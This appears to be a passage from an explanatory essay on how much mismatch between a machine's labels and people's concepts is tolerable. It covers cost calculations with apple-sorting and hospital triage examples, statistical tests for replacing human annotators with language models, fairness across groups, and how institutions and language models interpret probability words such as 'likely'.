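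Tests of ordinary size can't show that dangerous disagreements are rare enough. If 1,000 test cases contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For the triage machine, that would mean a loss of up to $30 a case. The hospital would need about 1,500 cases without a dangerous disagreement to lower that limit to the $20 it can bear.

All these figures assume that the cases in use resemble the ones in the test, so somebody has to keep checking that they do. The packer could have a person relabel 100 random apples a week and record their variety. The sample has to come from the crates that customers receive, because a supplier who chooses apples by the machine's labels can fill a small order with disputed ones. If the machine encounters a kind of apple that wasn't in the test, such as one with a sticker, it should pass it to a person.

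Repair lowers the cost of each disagreement without changing how often it happens. If shop staff notice half of the wrongly labelled apples while unpacking and swap them for 5 cents each, the average cost of this kind of mislabelling falls from 50 cents to 27.5 cents, and the expected loss falls to 1.3 cents. In triage, a nurse who rechecks waiting patients might catch 90% of the dangerous cases early enough to limit the cost to $100 each. The loss would then be much lower, at about $44 a case before counting the nurse's time, but still more than twice what the hospital can bear.

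### Comparing the machine with a second person

The hospital's alternative may be a second nurse, who would also sometimes disagree with the first. If she made the dangerous kind of mistake in 3% of cases, those mistakes would cost an average of $300 a case, and using the machine instead would cost only about $100 more. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical rule for deciding when a language model's labels may replace a person's.

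The test needs at least three people, and usually 50 to 100 examples that they have all labelled. It leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cleo label 100 apples, and Anna is left out. She and the model agree equally well with Ben and Cleo on 80 apples, she agrees better on 12, and the model agrees better on 8. Ties count for both, so Anna does at least as well as the model on 92% of the apples, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 88%.

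The user has to choose a margin, ε, which is a handicap in the model's favour because its labels are cheaper. The model beats Anna if

88% > 92% − ε

by more than chance would explain. With a margin of 15 points, it does. If the true gap were that large, a gap of 4 points or less would turn up in fewer than 1% of samples. With a margin of 10 points, the corresponding figure is about 9%, and the model fails, because the usual cut-off is 5%. The procedure then repeats this for Ben and Cleo, with a correction for running several tests. The model may replace a person if it beats at least half of them.

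Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers recruited online. They tested six models from 2024, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model passed with some wording of the request. But the results depended largely on the margin, since nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3 and almost none did below 0.05. Results also varied within a task. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

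The suggested margins reflect the cost of people's labour, which can be a bad guide to how much harm mistakes do. Experts get the largest margin because they are expensive and hard to find, but hospitals use experts where errors do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues do list the harm from mistakes among the things to consider, and they allow any margin that the user can justify. For triage, that justification has to come from a calculation like the one above. The test also treats all disagreements over a label alike, so calling a green apple red because of its sticker counts no more than disagreeing about whether a pinkish apple is red.

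A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), ties the margin to how much people disagree. It replaces one of three human labels for each item with the model's and measures how far agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this lets agreement fall from 0.88 to 0.868, or from 0.40 to 0.34. Models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness.

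One of the datasets included correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, the test can't detect a mistake that the model shares with people. It is also unreliable when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

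### Whose costs count

The packer loses the 10 cents when a red apple goes into the cheap crate. If he gives no refunds, the customer loses the 50 cents. A packer who counts only his own losses will put the cost of the mismatch at 0.2 cents an apple instead of 2.2. The difference is far greater in triage, because the hospital pays for unnecessary examinations while patients suffer from delays. Whoever profits from the machine should therefore not set the costs alone. For apples, a refund policy is enough to make the packer count the customer's loss. For triage, a body that answers to both patients and the hospital, such as a health regulator, should set the costs.

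The same kind of error can also affect some people more often than others. Suppose the dangerous disagreement occurs in 3% of cases for nine-tenths of patients and in 13% for the rest, perhaps because they describe their symptoms differently. The average is still 4%, but the smaller group loses about $1,300 a case and the larger one about $300.

Omar and colleagues found a real example in a set of conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Calderon and colleagues point out that when people label hate speech, the one person who notices that a text is offensive often belongs to an under-represented group. A majority vote would count that person's label as a mistake.

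The simplest protection is to calculate the loss for each group separately and require each loss to be within the limit. This needs more data, because each group has to supply enough labels, and it may rule out a machine that would help most people. The people who set the penalties for errors then have to decide openly whether that benefit justifies the extra harm to a few.

### How institutions fix the meaning of "probable"

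Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and drug regulators all have to tell many readers how likely something is, and all have found that readers understand words for probability differently. Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes discovering this as a senior American intelligence official. In March 1951, he and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the State Department official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the sentence.

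How much this disagreement mattered depended on what a reader would do. An official who would prepare for any attack with a chance above 10% would have acted whichever author he asked. An official who would prepare only for a chance above 50% would have acted on only some of the authors' answers. The tolerable mismatch in the meaning of a probability word is therefore small near the probability at which a decision changes, and large elsewhere.

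Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned odds to words. They began with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and settled on five bands between certainty and impossibility. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he chose his words, and Kent admitted that they had a point. His chart never became official. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey from the same period in which people largely agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but disagreed about many other expressions.

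The American agencies now have an official scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into seven bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The IPCC, which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has its own scale.

| Term | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
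| About an even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

Each scale can remove mismatches among its own users while creating new ones with outsiders. A 60% chance of rain is "likely" on the American intelligence scale but not on the IPCC's. The scale used in European drug leaflets is even further from everyday usage. A side effect is "very common" if it affects at least 1 in 10 people, "common" from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, "rare" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" below that. A side effect that affects 1 in 50 people is therefore "common", though few people would use that word for a train delay that happened on 1 journey in 50.

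Readers often don't follow such scales. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues found that people who read sentences from IPCC reports took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. Research on drug leaflets has found that patients who see only the word "common" greatly overestimate the risk. Writers don't always follow the scales either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale, and proposes four bands instead of seven. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a definition will do little good if its users find it a nuisance.

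Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, found that the language models of the time struggled with words that express probability, though further training helped considerably. People in a 2015 survey had taken "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 90%.

Newer models come much closer to people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 human studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher values for most of the others. For "likely" and "unlikely", their values were on average about 5 percentage points higher than people's. The largest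 gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. People are split over this word, with some putting it near 0% and others near 50%.

A gap of 5 points would rarely affect whether someone takes an umbrella, but it could matter to a patient who hears that a serious side effect is "unlikely" and assumes a lower risk than the model meant. The average also hides large differences between models. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and separately asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Answering 50 every time would have given an error of about 25. A reader can't learn what a model means by "likely" if the model doesn't use the word consistently.

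Context can also shift a word's meaning. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same word a higher probability when they judged the statement it described to be true, and this effect was much stronger in models than in people. A developer who wants a model to follow a fixed scale therefore has to test it on statements it judges false as well as ones it judges true. For most uses, it is simpler to have the model print the probability beside the word.

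### Tolerating a mismatch or reducing it

A mismatch within the limit may still be worth reducing if that costs less than the loss it prevents. At 2.2 cents an apple, a grower who sorts 10,000 apples loses $220, and one who sorts 10 million loses $220,000. If a $1,000 improvement would halve the disagreements, only the second grower should pay for it.

McCarthy distinguished two ways of making a rough concept more exact. One is to learn more about the thing itself. A child who can barely tell lemons from other yellow fruit may still find them in a supermarket, and can improve by learning more about lemons, which are a real species. The other is to refine the definition, as lawmakers and courts keep doing with "taxable income". Beyond a certain point, somebody has to choose what the term covers, because there is no fact left for an economist to discover. The boundary of "red" and the bands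 for "likely" are also choices of this kind.

A fixed definition takes little effort when there are many readers, since one strip of colours on the crate serves them all and nobody has to learn a new word for the machine's "red". It works best when the readers have to make the same decision and can see the definition as they read the word. It won't help readers who ignore it, and the evidence on probability words suggests that many will.

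Personal annotation changes the machine to suit the reader. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the person who will use it. The system could also collect labels only where its concepts match that person's least, though nobody yet knows how to find those places without a full set of labels. This approach suits a grocer who uses the same sorter every day, or a radiologist whose expertise crowd-workers lack, but it doesn't help with a label that thousands of strangers will read.

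Clarification settles individual cases without changing either meaning. If all 60 disputed apples are among the 100 pink-cheeked ones, the sorter can send those 100 to a person and avoid the batch's entire $22 loss. This saves money if each inspection costs less than 22 cents. If disagreements in triage were similarly confined to 100 recognisable cases in every 1,000, asking a nurse would be worth up to about $4,000 per case, so the hospital should clearly ask.

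But this works only if the machine can identify which cases are doubtful. It can flag a pinkish apple with a redness of 0.52, just above its cut-off of 0.5, but it won't flag a green apple with a red sticker if it gives that apple a redness of 0.97. Su and Cardie found a related weakness in the chatbots they tested, which rarely asked for clarification even when they could identify a question as ambiguous. If a machine can be confidently wrong and the mistake would be serious, a person also has to check some of the cases it doesn't flag.
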